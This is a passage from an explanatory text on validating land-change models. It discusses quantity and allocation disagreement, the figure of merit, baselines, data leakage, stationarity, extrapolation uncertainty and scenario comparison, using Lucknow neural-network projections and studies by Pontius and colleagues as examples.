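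Pontius (2000) tried to repair Kappa by proposing several variants, including one for location and one for quantity, but by 2011 Pontius was calling on researchers to abandon the whole family. Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025), in *A Call to Interpret Disagreement Components during Classification Assessment*, reviewed 200 articles that cite the 2011 call and found that about half had not followed its advice. Software may help keep Kappa in use. The manual page for *r.futures.validation*, a tool in the free mapping program GRASS, lists Kappa alongside Kappa Simulation and the figure of merit, so users get Kappa without asking for it.

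### Wrong amount or wrong place

The critics' alternative is to split the total error into quantity disagreement, which comes from simulating the wrong total areas, and allocation disagreement, which comes from putting the right totals in the wrong places. Varga, Pontius and colleagues, in *Intensity Analysis and the Figure of Merit's Components*, calculate both from the outcomes of the three-map comparison:

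quantity disagreement = |false alarms − misses|

allocation disagreement = 2 × the smaller of false alarms and misses

Wrong hits make up the rest of the error. For the weighted attention network, quantity disagreement is 5.22 − 4.61 = 0.61% of the area and allocation disagreement is 2 × 4.61 = 9.22%. By this calculation, the network simulated nearly the right amount of change but put most of it in the wrong place.

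Phapale and Sharma nevertheless report a quantity disagreement of 2.78% for the same network, using a different definition that compares the final area of each category instead of the total amount of change. Too much of the network's simulated change was new building, so its final map had about 11,300 more built-up cells than the observed map. This excess equals 2.4% of the study area and accounts for most of the 2.78%.

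The choice of definition matters even more for the unweighted plain network. Its final category areas are the most accurate of any model, with a quantity disagreement of 0.74%, but it simulated change on 4.75% of the area when the observed change was 8.08%. Much of the change it missed hardly affects the totals because it went in both directions, such as fields turning into vegetation while vegetation elsewhere turned into fields. Some of this observed change is probably mapping error, so the model may be more accurate than its misses suggest.

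With the definition based on category areas, modellers can also divide allocation disagreement into exchange and shift. Exchange is a swap between two categories, for example when the model shows buildings on field A and farmland on field B, but the reverse happened. Shift involves at least three categories, for example when the model shows buildings in place of a field, a field in place of a wood, and a wood in place of buildings. Exchange accounts for 7.16% of the area in the weighted attention network's map and shift for 0.09%. Nearly all of the map's allocation errors are therefore swaps between two categories, as expected where most change is from farmland to buildings.

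Whether errors of amount or location matter more depends on what the map is for. If every hectare of a forest holds the same amount of carbon, an estimate of emissions from clearing depends only on the total area cleared. If carbon varies from place to place, location matters too. Pontius tested this in Bolivia and found that the amount of simulated clearing could affect the carbon estimate more than its location did. A city planning water pipes needs to know where houses will be built, so a correct total is little help if the locations are wrong.

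### Near misses

If a model places a new house one cell from its real position, all the measures so far count two errors, a miss and a false alarm. They would count the same two errors if the model had placed the house twenty kilometres away, although for most purposes the nearer error is much less serious.

Modellers can allow for near misses by grouping cells into larger blocks and comparing the share of each category in each block. For example, in a block of four fields, builders might develop the north-east field when the model predicted development in the north-west one. Cell by cell, the maps disagree on half the block. At the coarser resolution, both show 25% built-up land and agree completely. If the model had predicted development in two fields, the simulated map would show 50%, and changing the resolution would not remove the excess. Allocation disagreement therefore shrinks as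 blocks get larger, but quantity disagreement for the whole area stays the same.

In *Useful techniques of validation for spatially explicit land-change models*, Pontius, Huffaker and Denman (2004) used this method to define the null resolution, the block size at which a model becomes as accurate as the null model. They tested the Geomod model on 22 towns in the Ipswich River watershed in Massachusetts and found a null resolution of about one kilometre. Geomod was more accurate than the null model only with blocks larger than this.

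That result is weak evidence that Geomod can predict the location of growth to within a kilometre or so. Pontius and colleagues also tested a model that spread the change evenly over the landscape, and with blocks larger than a kilometre it did almost as well as Geomod. At that scale, a model can beat the null model simply by including some growth. A coarse comparison therefore needs a random model as a baseline as well as the null model.

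Another method gives partial credit for being close. *A fuzzy set approach to assess the predictive accuracy of land use simulations* (van Vliet, Hagen-Zanker and colleagues, 2013) applies fuzzy sets, in which a match can be partly true instead of only true or false. The modeller has to decide how quickly credit falls with distance, and letting it fall slowly will make any model look better.

Where change tends to spread outwards, modellers can use a harder test than either the null model or random placement. In *Validating models of one-way land change*, Harati, Perez and colleagues (2021) studied mountain pine beetles, which kill trees in western Canada. Their baseline predicts that the beetles will infest the forest nearest to existing infestations. They added the baseline's map to the usual three and compared all four at once. This shows which of the model's hits the baseline would have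 missed, and whether errors lie near the old infestations or far from them. Their simulations underestimated new infestation close to the old ones, which a single overall score would not reveal.

Lucknow would be a good place for such a test, because it grew mostly at its edge and a rule that assigns new building to the nearest fields might score well. Phapale and Sharma did not include such a rule among their baselines. It is therefore unclear how much of the networks' 21% or 22% reflects more than cities' tendency to grow at their edges. Harati and colleagues cite a review of 114 land-change modelling studies, of which only 30% used any baseline or benchmark.

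### The shape of the simulated change

Some users care less about exact positions than about the pattern of land use. An ecologist may want to know whether a forest will survive as one large block or as many fragments. Modellers can compare the number of patches in each map, their average size and the length of their edges, as Liang and colleagues did with the number of patches in Wuhan.

Measures of the number, size and shape of patches should be used alongside a check on location. Turning the observed map upside down would leave all three unchanged but put nearly every patch in the wrong place. Conversely, the Lucknow models placed a fair amount of new building correctly but simulated a more compact city than the real one.

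Varga and colleagues modelled land change from 2006 to 2012 in a 25 by 25 kilometre square around Tokaj, in north-eastern Hungary. The simulated map was 97% correct, but almost all of this agreement came from land that stayed the same. Only 1.12% of the area had changed, and hits, where simulated and observed change coincide, covered 0.02%. The model simulated change on 1.53% of the area, so placing that change at random would also have produced hits on about 0.02% (1.12% × 1.53%).

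The map shows why the model failed. The model's neighbourhood rule made each category grow around the edges of its existing patches, which produced long, winding strips, while the real changes were compact and isolated. Varga and colleagues had left out suitability maps because they wanted to demonstrate the measures, not produce the best forecast, so the result is weak evidence of how well a full version would do. But the shapes made it clear that the neighbourhood rule was at fault, and the team advised removing it before trying anything more complicated.

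### Thirteen applications compared

Pontius, Boersma and colleagues (2008) ran the best-known test of land change models in general, reported in *Comparing the input, output, and validation maps*. They invited modellers to submit a starting map, an observed final map and a simulated final map for any place they had studied, and received 13 applications of nine models, from seven laboratories and nine countries.

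In 12 of the 13 cases, the area of error was larger than the area of correctly predicted change (hits), so the figure of merit, which is hits divided by the sum of hits and errors, was below 50%. The exception was Perinet in Madagascar, where the model only had to predict which forest would disappear.

Even so, 7 of the 13 were more accurate overall than their null models. Both results are possible because a model needs only more hits than false alarms to beat its null model, while misses also count towards its total error. For example, a model that predicts the right amount of a single transition and has a figure of merit of 40% would beat its null model but still have more error than correctly predicted change.

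Percentage agreement would have given a very different ranking. Pontius and colleagues explain in their 2018 review of the exercise that Santa Barbara in California had the highest agreement, 97%, because little of the land changed and the model simulated less than half that amount of change. Perinet had the highest figure of merit, but its agreement of 81% was just below the median. Cho Don in Vietnam had the lowest agreement, 54%, mainly because it had the most change.

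The amount of observed change was the best predictor of a model's figure of merit. Every application that scored below 15% was in a place where less than 10% of the land had changed. Pontius and colleagues conclude that small amounts of change are hard to predict, but part of this relationship comes from how the measure is calculated. Random placement scores p/(2 − p), where p is the share of land that changes, which gives 2% where 4% of the land changes, 5% where 10% changes, and 33% where half of it changes. A figure of merit of 20% is therefore a much better result in a stable landscape than in one that is changing fast, and a fair comparison between places would include the random baseline for each score.

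The applications also differed in how hard the modellers had made the task. Seven of them took the final area of each category from the observed map, so they could only be wrong about location. One of the two Dutch applications had a much harder task, with 15 categories and no single transition covering as much as 1% of the country. The other Dutch model worked with shares of many land uses in each cell. Reducing each cell to its largest category for the comparison created more differences between the maps than the simulated change did. For these reasons, the team refused to rank the models, although audiences usually asked which was best.

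Not all the errors were serious. In 7 of the 13 applications, most errors were misplacements over fairly short distances, and these errors shrank when the team compared the maps in blocks 64 cells wide. But the width of a block depends on the size of its cells. In Lucknow it would be more than three kilometres, so an error that disappeared at that scale could still put a suburb in the wrong district.

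Errors in the observed maps limit what any such comparison can show. Many producers of land-cover maps accept 85% accuracy, but many study areas change by less than 15%. In three of the 13 applications, the modellers suspected that mapping errors accounted for much of the apparent change. A model can't predict those errors, and even if it could, its higher score would not mean that it represented the landscape better.

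### When a score is good enough

Some organisations need a minimum score for how well a simulated map matches the observed one. For example, the Verified Carbon Standard sets rules for projects that sell carbon credits for protecting forests. Credits are calculated against a baseline that a model supplies, so a project earns more if its model simulates more clearing.

According to Pontius, an earlier version of one of the standard's methods required a figure of merit of at least 50% or 80%, depending on the landscape. Pontius had seen only one model score above 50%. Later rules lowered the threshold to the share of the region that people cleared during the calibration period. Projects that missed it could still qualify, for example by showing they had tested at least three models and used the best. In nine uses of the measure by approved projects, scores ranged from 0.06% to 11.70%.

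The lower threshold can be too easy to meet. In Bolivia, people cleared 1.1% of the forest during the calibration period, from 2005 to 2010, so a model would need a figure of merit of at least 1.1% to pass. They cleared 1.5% of the remaining forest from 2010 to 2014, so a map that showed all of it disappearing by 2014 would score 1.5% and pass. The threshold therefore does little to stop a project from exaggerating the clearing it claims to prevent.

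In their 2025 review, Pontius and colleagues go further and call the idea of an acceptable score unscientific. They want researchers to report the kinds of error that bear on their question, without declaring the result good. That would also relieve the pressure on some modellers, who said during discussions of the 13 applications that they felt they had to claim good performance to get published. But a carbon registry or planning office still needs some standard for deciding whether to use a map, and it can at least choose one that fits the decision.

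In *Linking land change model evaluation to model objective*, Sangermano and Pontius evaluated models of how deforestation affects biodiversity in Bolivia. By separating the errors that mattered for biodiversity from those that did not, they identified the models that best represented biodiversity losses, which cell-by-cell scores had not revealed.

The same reasoning would lead different users in Lucknow to different models. An agency that needs only the total built-up area to plan the water supply would do best with the unweighted plain network, which got the final areas almost exactly right. An agency that wants to inspect farmland before builders reach it might prefer the random forest, despite its low agreement, because it found 65% of the cells that became built-up. The inspectors would have to accept that about seven in ten of the cells the model marked for building stayed unbuilt.

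## Testing a model on the past, and what the test shows about the future

A model's match with an observed map is evidence of predictive skill only if the model used neither that map nor anything that reveals its contents. Modellers therefore try to hold back some data from calibration and use it for validation. This separation is often incomplete, and even when it is complete, the test only measures how well the model predicts a past period.

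### Holding back a decade or a district

Modellers can hold back data by time or by place, and Phapale and Sharma did both in Lucknow. They fitted their networks to the changes of 1990–2000 and 2000–2010, and kept 2010–2020 for a single final test. They also divided the map into blocks of 128 by 128 cells, about six by seven kilometres, and set aside a random fifth of the blocks to check the networks during training.

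They held back whole blocks because neighbouring cells resemble each other, so a network trained on the cells around a field already has a good deal of information about it. For the same reason, they discarded every window of cells that crossed the edge of a block. That left 3,128 windows for training and 604 for checking.

Testing a model on held-back blocks shows whether rules learned in one part of the city work in another part during the same years. It can't show whether the rules will last, because builders in both parts faced the same economy and the same laws. If a building boom ends in 2010, for example, a test on blocks from the 2000s won't detect the change. Testing on a held-back decade is therefore more relevant for a projection.

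Some modellers have no later map, so they run the model backwards. Rosa and colleagues describe a model of Ecuador that started in 1991 and simulated land use back to 1974, for which census data existed. The correlations between simulated and recorded land use ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. These correlations probably overstate how well the model simulates change, because they compare whole patterns of land use, and much of the farmland of 1991 was presumably farmland in 1974 too.

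### How the answer leaks into the model

Pontius and colleagues define calibration as a step that may use only information from the start of the simulated period or earlier. Most of the 13 applications they compared also used later information to calibrate.

Seven of the 13 took the true final areas from the observed map, because the modellers wanted to test only where the model placed the change. These tests leave out any error in the areas themselves, which nobody making a real projection knows in advance. A modeller in 2010 who extended Lucknow's transition rates from the 2000s would have projected about 17,500 too many built-up cells for 2020, or 3.8% of the study area. At least that many cells would have been wrong, however well the model placed them.

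Maps of roads and reserves can also leak information about later years in ways that are harder to notice, as the 2026 road map may have done in Lucknow. If a developer builds a road in 2015 to serve a new suburb, a model given that road as an input for 2010 will seem to have predicted the suburb.

Interviews can also leak information about the outcome into a model. The team behind SAMBA, the agent-based model of Cho Don in Vietnam, interviewed farmers after the simulated period had ended. This suited the team's aim of exploring scenarios with local people, but it means that a match with the final map would be weak evidence that the model can forecast.

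Strictly separating the data used to build a model from the data used to test it can leave modellers with few maps to use. Modellers simulating change in Worcester, Massachusetts, after 1971 left out digital maps of roads and protected areas because the maps contained later information, so they had only slope and surface geology. A later analysis found that the map of protected areas would have added few hits anyway, because it shows where building is prohibited but doesn't identify the few other places where it will happen.

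Separating the calibration and validation periods also shortens the record available for each. One of the Dutch applications had seven years for calibration and four for validation, so there was little land-use change to learn from or predict. Pontius and colleagues recommend digitising historical maps to lengthen such records.

Repeated testing leaks information from the test data into the model, even if every input has the right date. In *Assessing the quality of land system models*, Brown, Millington and Rounsevell (2023) call it "valibration" when modellers vary a model's parameters until its output matches the test data.

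When a modeller tests many versions of a model and reports only the best, luck can inflate the reported score. Suppose 20 equally good versions of the weighted attention network for Lucknow have figures of merit that average 21%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, as in the three training runs of Phapale and Sharma. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 20 will score about 23.6% on average, purely by luck. Phapale and Sharma limited this problem by testing each configuration once and reporting all of them.

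### Choosing a model by the wrong score

Testing on held-back data can also lead a modeller to choose the wrong model. Phapale and Sharma scored their networks on the held-back blocks by macro F1. A category's F1 score combines the share of its actual cells that the model identifies with the share of the cells the model assigns to it that are correct. Macro F1 averages these scores over all categories, and it includes cells that never changed.

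| Network | Macro F1 on held-back blocks (%) | Simulated change, 2010–2020 (% of area) | Figure of merit, 2010–2020 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, unweighted | 80.4 | 4.2 | 19.3 |
| Plain, unweighted | 80.3 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Attention, weighted | 76.5 | 7.5 | 21.0 |
| Plain, weighted | 76.0 | 8.6 | 22.0 |

Macro F1 ranks the models in exactly the reverse order of figure of merit, although some of the differences are too small to mean much. Choosing by macro F1 would have selected the unweighted attention network, which simulated only about half of the observed 8.1% change.

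The null model, which predicts no change, has a macro F1 of 81.8% on the test decade, slightly higher than that of any trained model. A modeller who maximises this score therefore tends to select networks that predict very little change.

Phapale and Sharma recommend choosing by figure of merit on the held-back blocks instead. That would suit the purpose better, but it could favour a model that predicts too much building, because a model can overpredict change and still score well. In the test decade, the weighted attention network predicted 1.3 times as many new built-up cells as the observed map shows. Phapale and Sharma used the same configuration for 2030, so some of the growth it projects may also be excess.

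### When a map error looks like change

Suppose that nothing changes between two dates, and that two maps with two categories are each 95% accurate. If their errors are independent, one map will be right and the other wrong on

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of the area. That is more than all the change recorded in Lucknow in the 2010s. With maps that are 85% accurate, the false change rises to 25.5%. A model trained on such maps learns some of the errors as if they were rules of land use. In the test, it then loses points for failing to predict a new set of errors.

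Mapping every year by the same method reduces the false change that map errors create. The Lucknow maps come from a series that is about 81% accurate across ten basic land-cover types. Independent errors at that rate would produce false change on at least 31% of the area, but the maps show only 8.1% change. Merging the types into four categories removes some errors. Most of the others probably repeat from map to map, as when the same orchard is mislabeled as cropland every time. Repeated errors don't look like change, but they can hide real change in the orchards.

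Some of the models' apparent misses may also be mapping errors, in places where nothing changed and the model was right. In single runs of the attention network and the random forest, 44% to 56% of the missed cells had switched among farmland, vegetation and water on the maps. The maps separate some of these categories poorly. For vegetation, the F1 score between the Lucknow map and the European Space Agency's was only 12%.

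Pontius and Petrova, in *Assessing a predictive model of land change using uncertain data* (2010), calculated how accurate maps must be before a poor test result can be attributed to the model rather than to errors in the maps. Their model of Central Massachusetts simulated too much new building between 1971 and 1999 and put it in the wrong places. If each category on the 1999 map is more than 82% accurate, the model's error is larger than the map's. Partial evidence suggested that the maps were more accurate than that, so the poor result was probably due to the model.

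The threshold was fairly low because the model was so inaccurate. By the same logic, if a model is wrong on only 5% of the area, the map would have to be roughly 95% accurate before the model's errors could be distinguished from the map's. Mapping errors therefore make it harder to confirm that a model is accurate than to show that it is inaccurate.

### How often modellers test at all

Of the 48 tropical forest models that Rosa and colleagues reviewed, 27 were tested against data from a single year and six against data from two, three or four years. For several of the 27, the test period was the same as the calibration period. The other 15 had no clear test. For five of these, the modellers argued that their approach had passed a test elsewhere. For two others they compared the maps by eye, and for one they cited a lack of data. A test elsewhere is weak support, because the same driver can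 matter in one part of the Amazon and not in another.

In 2016, van Vliet and colleagues published *A review of current calibration and validation practices in land-change modeling*, which covers 114 applications from 2010 to 2014. They found no reported validation in 31% of the applications and no description of the calibration in 18%. Most modellers who did validate checked the location of land uses, but few checked the pattern.

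According to Brown, Millington and Rounsevell, a 2017 review found that 55% of behavioural models, which simulate people's decisions, had no validation. This newer figure does not show that practice got worse after 2016, because behavioural models are harder to test and made up only a small part of the earlier sample. Brown, Millington and Rounsevell add that validation usually consists of one comparison, often with data the modeller had already used for calibration.

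### From a past score to a future map

Suppose that a model passes a clean test. The argument that its projection is therefore reliable needs three premises:

1. The model reproduced a past period because its rules are roughly right.
2. The process that changes the land is stationary, so the same rules will continue to apply.
3. The projection looks no further ahead than the test did.

If all three hold, the projection should be about as accurate as the simulation in the test. Each premise can fail separately.

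### One history out of many

Different rules can produce the same map, as happens with agent-based models. Modellers call this equifinality. The National Research Council gives the example of a region where all farmers are equally cautious, which might have the same pattern of farming as one where their caution varies widely.

A model with the right rules can still produce the wrong map, because land-use change is often path dependent, with small early events shaping what comes later. The National Research Council gives the example of a company choosing a site for a new facility. The choice is hard to predict, but the facility will attract urban growth wherever it is built.

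Suppose a company chooses between two equally good sites, north and south of a town, and 100 houses follow it. A model with the right rules places the company in the north in half of its runs. If the company really went north, those runs could score 100% on the figure of merit and the others would score 0%. A worse model, whose rules always place growth in the north, would score 100% every time. The modeller has only one observed map, so the worse model looks better. Brown, Millington and Rounsevell make the same point in general terms when they say that data record only one of the histories that the same processes could have produced.

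Daniel Brown and colleagues addressed this problem in 2005. The National Research Council reports that they distinguished predictive accuracy, which requires the model's output to match the real pattern closely, from process accuracy, which requires the model to work as the real process does. They also proposed a way to measure how much uncertainty about location comes from path dependence.

A simple version is to run the model many times and separate the cells that get the same land use in nearly every run from those that vary. In the example, the old town would be stable and both building sites would vary. An error in the old town would therefore count against the model much more than an error about which site is built on. But this approach assumes that the model represents chance correctly, so a modeller could excuse almost any error by adding more randomness to the rules.

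Van Vliet and colleagues found random variation in the models used in 51 of the 114 applications, and they warn that some outcomes will be correct by chance. A single run that matches the past is therefore weaker evidence than a good average over many runs.

### When the process changes

Chen and Pontius (2010), in *Diagnostic tools to evaluate a spatial land change projection along a gradient*, ran the Geomod model for Central Massachusetts and sorted its hits, misses and false alarms by the slope of the land. The model simulated too much change on flat land and too little on steep slopes. One reason was a clear failure of stationarity, meaning that slope had a different relationship to change in the calibration period than in the period the model was predicting.

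Builders may have used up the best flat sites, or planning rules may have changed. Either change would make a rule learned from the earlier period misleading in the later one. A single score for the whole map would have shown how wrong the model was, but not that its errors depended on slope.

Modellers can look for such shifts before they run a model. The National Research Council points out that a process may be stationary by one measure and not by another, so they need to check the measures their model relies on. In Lucknow, the rates at which farmland and vegetation became built-up both changed, but not together:

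| Decade | Farmland to built-up (%) | Vegetation to built-up (%) | Vegetation rate divided by farmland rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 1.5 |
| 2000–2010 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 2010–2020 | 6.7 | 13.7 | 2.0 |

The maps suggest that builders preferred farmland to vegetation in the 2000s, and vegetation to farmland in the next decade. Vegetation is an unreliable category on these maps, so mapping errors may explain part of the reversal, but a model trained only on the 2000s maps would learn the wrong preference either way.

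Where past trends have varied this much, the National Research Council sees little sense in a business-as-usual scenario, because "historic business has not been usual".

A stationary process can still be partly random, and a model will then often predict change in the wrong fields. So it is too strong, as a general rule, to treat errors in a test as a sign that the patterns of the calibration period did not continue, as Pontius and colleagues do. Errors that follow a driver, as they followed slope in Massachusetts, are much better evidence of a changed process than errors scattered at random.

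Many scenarios deliberately assume conditions that differ from those of the past. A test on 2010–2020 can't show how Lucknow's builders would respond to planning controls they did not face then. Brown, Millington and Rounsevell warn that scenario studies are likely to take models beyond the range of the data used to validate them, and that models tied closely to past change are unlikely to represent very different futures.

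### How far ahead a test can reach

The Lucknow study tested its models over one decade and then projected one decade ahead. Van Vliet and colleagues found, however, that modellers often simulated longer periods than they had used for calibration and validation. The tropical models that Rosa and colleagues reviewed projected a median of 20 years ahead, and one projected 120 years ahead.

Pontius and Spencer (2005), in *Uncertainty in extrapolations of predictive land-change models*, tried to estimate how a model's accuracy declines as it predicts further ahead. They measured the model's accuracy on past data, assumed that it would eventually fall to that of a random map, and used the test result to estimate how quickly. For Geomod in Central Massachusetts, the estimated accuracy falls to 90% after 14 years and almost to that of a random map after 200.

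A simple curve gives a sense of the years between. With two categories, random labels are right half the time. If the margin above 50% shrinks by the same proportion each year, accuracy after t years is

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8<sup>t/14</sup>

This gives 90% after 14 years, 82% after 28, 60% after 100 and 52% after 200.

In *Visualizing certainty of extrapolations from models of land change*, Pontius, Versluis and Malizia (2006) used the same assumption for the Plum Island Ecosystems, a research site in Massachusetts. They calibrated Geomod on 1971–1985, tested it on 1985–1999, then recalibrated it on the later period and projected change for about a century. The expected accuracy in 2097 was 68%, compared with 50% for a random map.

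These figures are more useful than a century-long projection with no warning. But the decline to randomness is an assumption, and neither study tested a period close to a century. The real decline could be slower in a landscape where most forest is protected, or faster after a change in the economy.

The figures also refer to whole-map accuracy, which mostly measures how much land stayed the same. In Lucknow, judging by the change recorded in each decade, an unchanged copy of the 1990 map would match between 75% and 82% of the 2020 map. The figure of merit has a different problem over long periods, because random placement of change scores higher when more land changes. A model's score can therefore rise with the length of the forecast without any gain in skill.

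### Why no test can verify a land change model

In 1994, Oreskes and colleagues argued more generally that nobody can verify, or prove true, a model of a natural system in the earth sciences. Proof is possible in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where all the rules and starting points are known, but natural systems are open to outside influences, and researchers know only some of them. A city's growth likewise depends on interest rates, migration and court decisions that no land change model fully includes.

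A match between the predicted and actual maps does not prove that the model's rules are right. Other rules could give the same match, or errors could cancel out, as they did in the category totals of Lucknow's unweighted plain network.

Oreskes and colleagues argue that agreement with observations can support a model but never establish that it is true. Brown, Millington and Rounsevell cite a later ecological review that built on this argument. According to the review, agreement may be spurious, the test data may be wrong, and a single test reduces a complex judgement to a pass or fail.

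The argument is sound, but planners do not need proof. Weather models also describe an open system, and people rely on them because forecasters can check their predictions every day. A land change modeller with one map per decade can make very few checks, and this is a greater practical weakness of land-use projections than the impossibility of proof.

### What a past test can still do

A failed test can be informative, even though a passed one proves little. The 2010–2020 test showed that the random forest model for Lucknow predicted more than twice as much new building as appeared, which a planner could not have known beforehand. The failure might come from bad rules or from a change in the process, and either is a reason to distrust the model's next projection.

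Researchers can also use a model's errors to find ways to improve it. Chen and Pontius used the errors on steep and flat land to look for variables missing from the model. Pontius and colleagues suggest that researchers may learn more from inaccurate predictions than from accurate ones.

Brown, Millington and Rounsevell argue that rejecting models too early for poor test results could leave researchers with a few similar methods, which might all fail together when conditions change. They also cite evidence that withholding data for testing can make a model less robust, because it has less to learn from. Phapale and Sharma faced this trade-off when they retrained their network on all three decades, leaving none for a test. Neither objection is a reason to skip the test, since a modeller can keep a failed model for research without giving its map to a planner.

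Testing a model on more than one period makes the results more useful. Lucknow's maps allow two tests of a Markov chain. Applying the 1990s rates to the 2000 map gives growth of about 16,700 built-up cells by 2010. Actual growth was about 44,000 cells, so the projection was 62% too low. The 2000s rates overestimated the next decade's growth by 84%, as an earlier section showed.

If the rates of the 2010s continue, growth by 2030 will be about 49 square kilometres. If that projection is wrong by as much as the earlier ones were, the real figure could be from 27 to 130 square kilometres. The three runs of the Lucknow network gave a much narrower range of 70 to 113. Two tests are too few to attach a probability to the wider range, and growth in the 2020s could fall outside it.

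## Telling the effect of a scenario from the error of the model

Scenario studies usually publish several maps for readers to compare. If the "ecological protection" map has less building than the "rapid development" map, some of the difference may come from errors in the model rather than from the policy. Under either scenario, the model can simulate the wrong amount of change or put it in the wrong place.

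Pontius and Neeti (2010), in *Uncertainty in the difference between maps of future land change scenarios*, examined when maps of two scenarios differ meaningfully. They compared two scenarios for the Plum Island Ecosystems, a research site in Massachusetts, using two methods of handling uncertainty. The first takes the amount of change as an assumption of the scenario and measures only what the model adds by choosing where the change occurs. The second uses the model's error on past data to estimate how wrong the future maps may be. The first method gave clear limits for the difference between the maps, but under the second, the uncertainty could be so great that the maps did not differ meaningfully.

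### The least and the most that two maps can differ

Suppose that forest can become housing and nothing else can change. Scenario A converts 8% of the study area and scenario B converts 12%, both from the same starting map. The two maps are most alike if B converts every cell that A converts, plus an extra 4%. They are least alike if A and B have no converted cells in common, in which case they differ on 8% + 12% = 20% of the area. In general, for scenarios that convert shares a and b,

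|a − b| ≤ difference ≤ a + b

A and B can reach the upper limit only if there is enough forest for their cells not to overlap. If forest covers only 15% of the area, they must overlap on at least 5% of the area, so they can differ on at most 10%.

These limits hold regardless of the model's accuracy. The assumed amounts of change alone account for 4 percentage points of the difference. Anything above that, up to 16 more points, comes from where the model places the change.

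Suppose scenario A converts 8% of the area and scenario B converts 12%. If the model ranks all cells by suitability and converts them from the top down, using the same ranking for both scenarios, the two maps will differ on exactly 4% of the area. If the model places the change at random, the maps will differ on about 18% (8% × 88% + 12% × 92%), and even two runs of scenario A will differ on about 15%. A large difference is therefore not evidence that the scenarios have strong effects. If only one scenario includes a new highway, a large difference may be what the modeller intended, but the modeller should first check how much repeated runs of one scenario differ.

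Pontius and Neeti prefer to treat the amounts as assumptions because this separates the differences due to the scenarios from those due to the model. The weakness is that the minimum difference follows directly from the assumed amounts, so a modeller who wants two scenarios to look different can assume amounts that are further apart, as with the unsupported factors of 0.7 and 1.3 described earlier. The approach also suits only models that take a demand figure as input, such as CLUE-S, because in SLEUTH or the Lucknow network an error in the amount is an error of the model.

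### When past error hides the difference

An earlier study of Plum Island, described in the previous section, estimated that a map for 2097 would be correct on 68% of the land. At that accuracy, each scenario map would be wrong on 32% of the land, eight times the 4% on which A and B must differ.

A simplified calculation shows how model error can hide the effect of a scenario. Suppose there are two categories, each map has a 68% chance of being right about any cell if its scenario comes true, and the errors in the two maps are independent. The real futures would then differ with a probability of 43.5% (2 × 0.68 × 0.32) where the maps agree, and 56.5% where they disagree. If the maps differ on 4% of the area, the lowest possible difference, the expected difference between the real futures is 44.0% of the area. If the maps differ on 20%, the highest possible difference, the expected difference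 is 46.1%, only about two points more.

But two futures that convert 8% and 12% of the same landscape can't differ on 44% of it. The 44% figure comes mainly from assuming that the errors are independent. The same model makes both maps from the same starting map, so if it wrongly treats a marsh as good building land in one, it will probably do so in the other. If the two maps had exactly the same errors, the real futures would differ exactly where the maps do, and the 4% difference would be correct even though each map was wrong on 32% of the area.

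How much a model's past error undermines a comparison of scenarios depends on how much of that error the scenario maps share. Validation can't measure how much they share, because only one of the scenarios can come true in a given place.

There is still a good case for carrying over the validation error. A planner can't tell from the limits of 4% and 20% whether the fields marked for building are the ones at risk. The two maps also don't share every kind of error. If the model wrongly predicts how builders respond to a planning law, the error affects only the scenario that includes the law, so the whole error appears in the difference between the maps.

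Modellers can also mistake the effect of a scenario's assumptions for model error. *Future land-use change predictions using Dyna-Clue to support mosquito-borne disease risk assessment* compared five scenario maps for 2020, made with a later version of CLUE-S, with the observed map for that year. The "normal development" scenario had a Kappa of 0.98. Two scenarios of major urban growth and one of nature protection scored about 0.51, and "reduced agriculture expansion" averaged 0.45. These four scores are low mostly because the scenarios did not happen. The high score is weak evidence of the model's skill, because normal development continued the 2014–2020 trend, which includes the test year.

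### Three runs of Lucknow in 2030

Phapale and Sharma ran their Lucknow projection three times under one scenario, changing only the random starting point, so any difference between the runs comes from the model. The runs project growth in built-up land of 21.7% to 35.0%, or about 70 to 113 square kilometres.

The new building covers about 5.7% of the study area in the lowest run and 9.2% in the highest, so by the limits worked out above, the two maps could differ on 3.5% to 15% of the area. All three runs put the same category on 95.3% of the area, so these two can differ on no more than 4.7%, which is close to the minimum. At least nine-tenths of the new building in the lowest run must therefore also appear in the highest. The runs differ mainly in how much Lucknow grows by 2030, rather than in where it grows next.

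That disagreement is large enough to reverse the apparent effect of a policy. A modeller might represent farmland protection by removing 30% of the new building from the network's output. If the baseline comes from the lowest run and the protection scenario from the highest, the baseline city grows by 70 square kilometres and the protected city by 79, so protection appears to increase building. Using the same trained network for both scenarios avoids this, because both maps then share the effect of the random start. Repeating the comparison with each of the three networks would show that protection reduces growth by between 21 and 34 square kilometres.

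The three runs for 2030 differ on 4.7% of the study area, about half the 10.0% that the same type of network got wrong in the 2010–2020 test. The range of 22% to 35% therefore measures the effect of randomness in training and leaves out most other sources of error.

### Splitting the spread among global models

Many teams make global projections, so researchers can compare different models as well as runs of the same model. In *Hotspots of uncertainty in land‐use and land‐cover change projections*, Prestele, Alexander and colleagues (2016) collected 43 simulations from 11 models. Five of the models report totals for world regions, and six produce maps. The researchers accepted existing simulations and did not require a common scenario or starting map. This allowed them to include more models, but two simulations could then differ in model, scenario and starting map at once.

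To separate the reasons, they described each simulation with nine variables. One measured how far its land areas in 2010 differed from UN Food and Agriculture Organization statistics. Two described the model by its type and number of cells. The other six described the scenario, including population, economic growth, trade and carbon dioxide. They then used a regression to relate the projected area of each land use to these variables, and an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation each variable accounted for, with a residual term for the rest.

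The starting data were the largest source of variation in projected pasture and forest, and accounted for almost all the variation in pasture in Canada and in India and South Asia. The models differed less in their figures for present cropland, but their cropland projections moved further apart over time because of both their scenarios and their methods. Model characteristics dominated for cropland in Brazil and in Australia and New Zealand during the second half of the century, while scenario variables mattered almost as much as model characteristics in China.

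*Assessing uncertainties in land cover projections* (Alexander, Prestele and colleagues, 2017) analysed 75 simulations from 18 global and European models. Those 43 simulations came from this larger collection, so the two results are not independent. For 2010, 95% of the estimates of world cropland lay between 1,290 and 1,650 million hectares. For 2100, the same range was 930 to 2,670 million hectares, a width of 1,740 million, which is more than all the cropland in the world today.

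In most cases, the characteristics of the model explained at least as much of the variation in projected global land-use areas as the scenario did. Models of the whole economy projected less cropland than models of farming and forestry alone. Alexander and colleagues suggest this may be because food prices rise less in the whole-economy models, which gives farmers less reason to clear land, but they could not identify which assumption was responsible.

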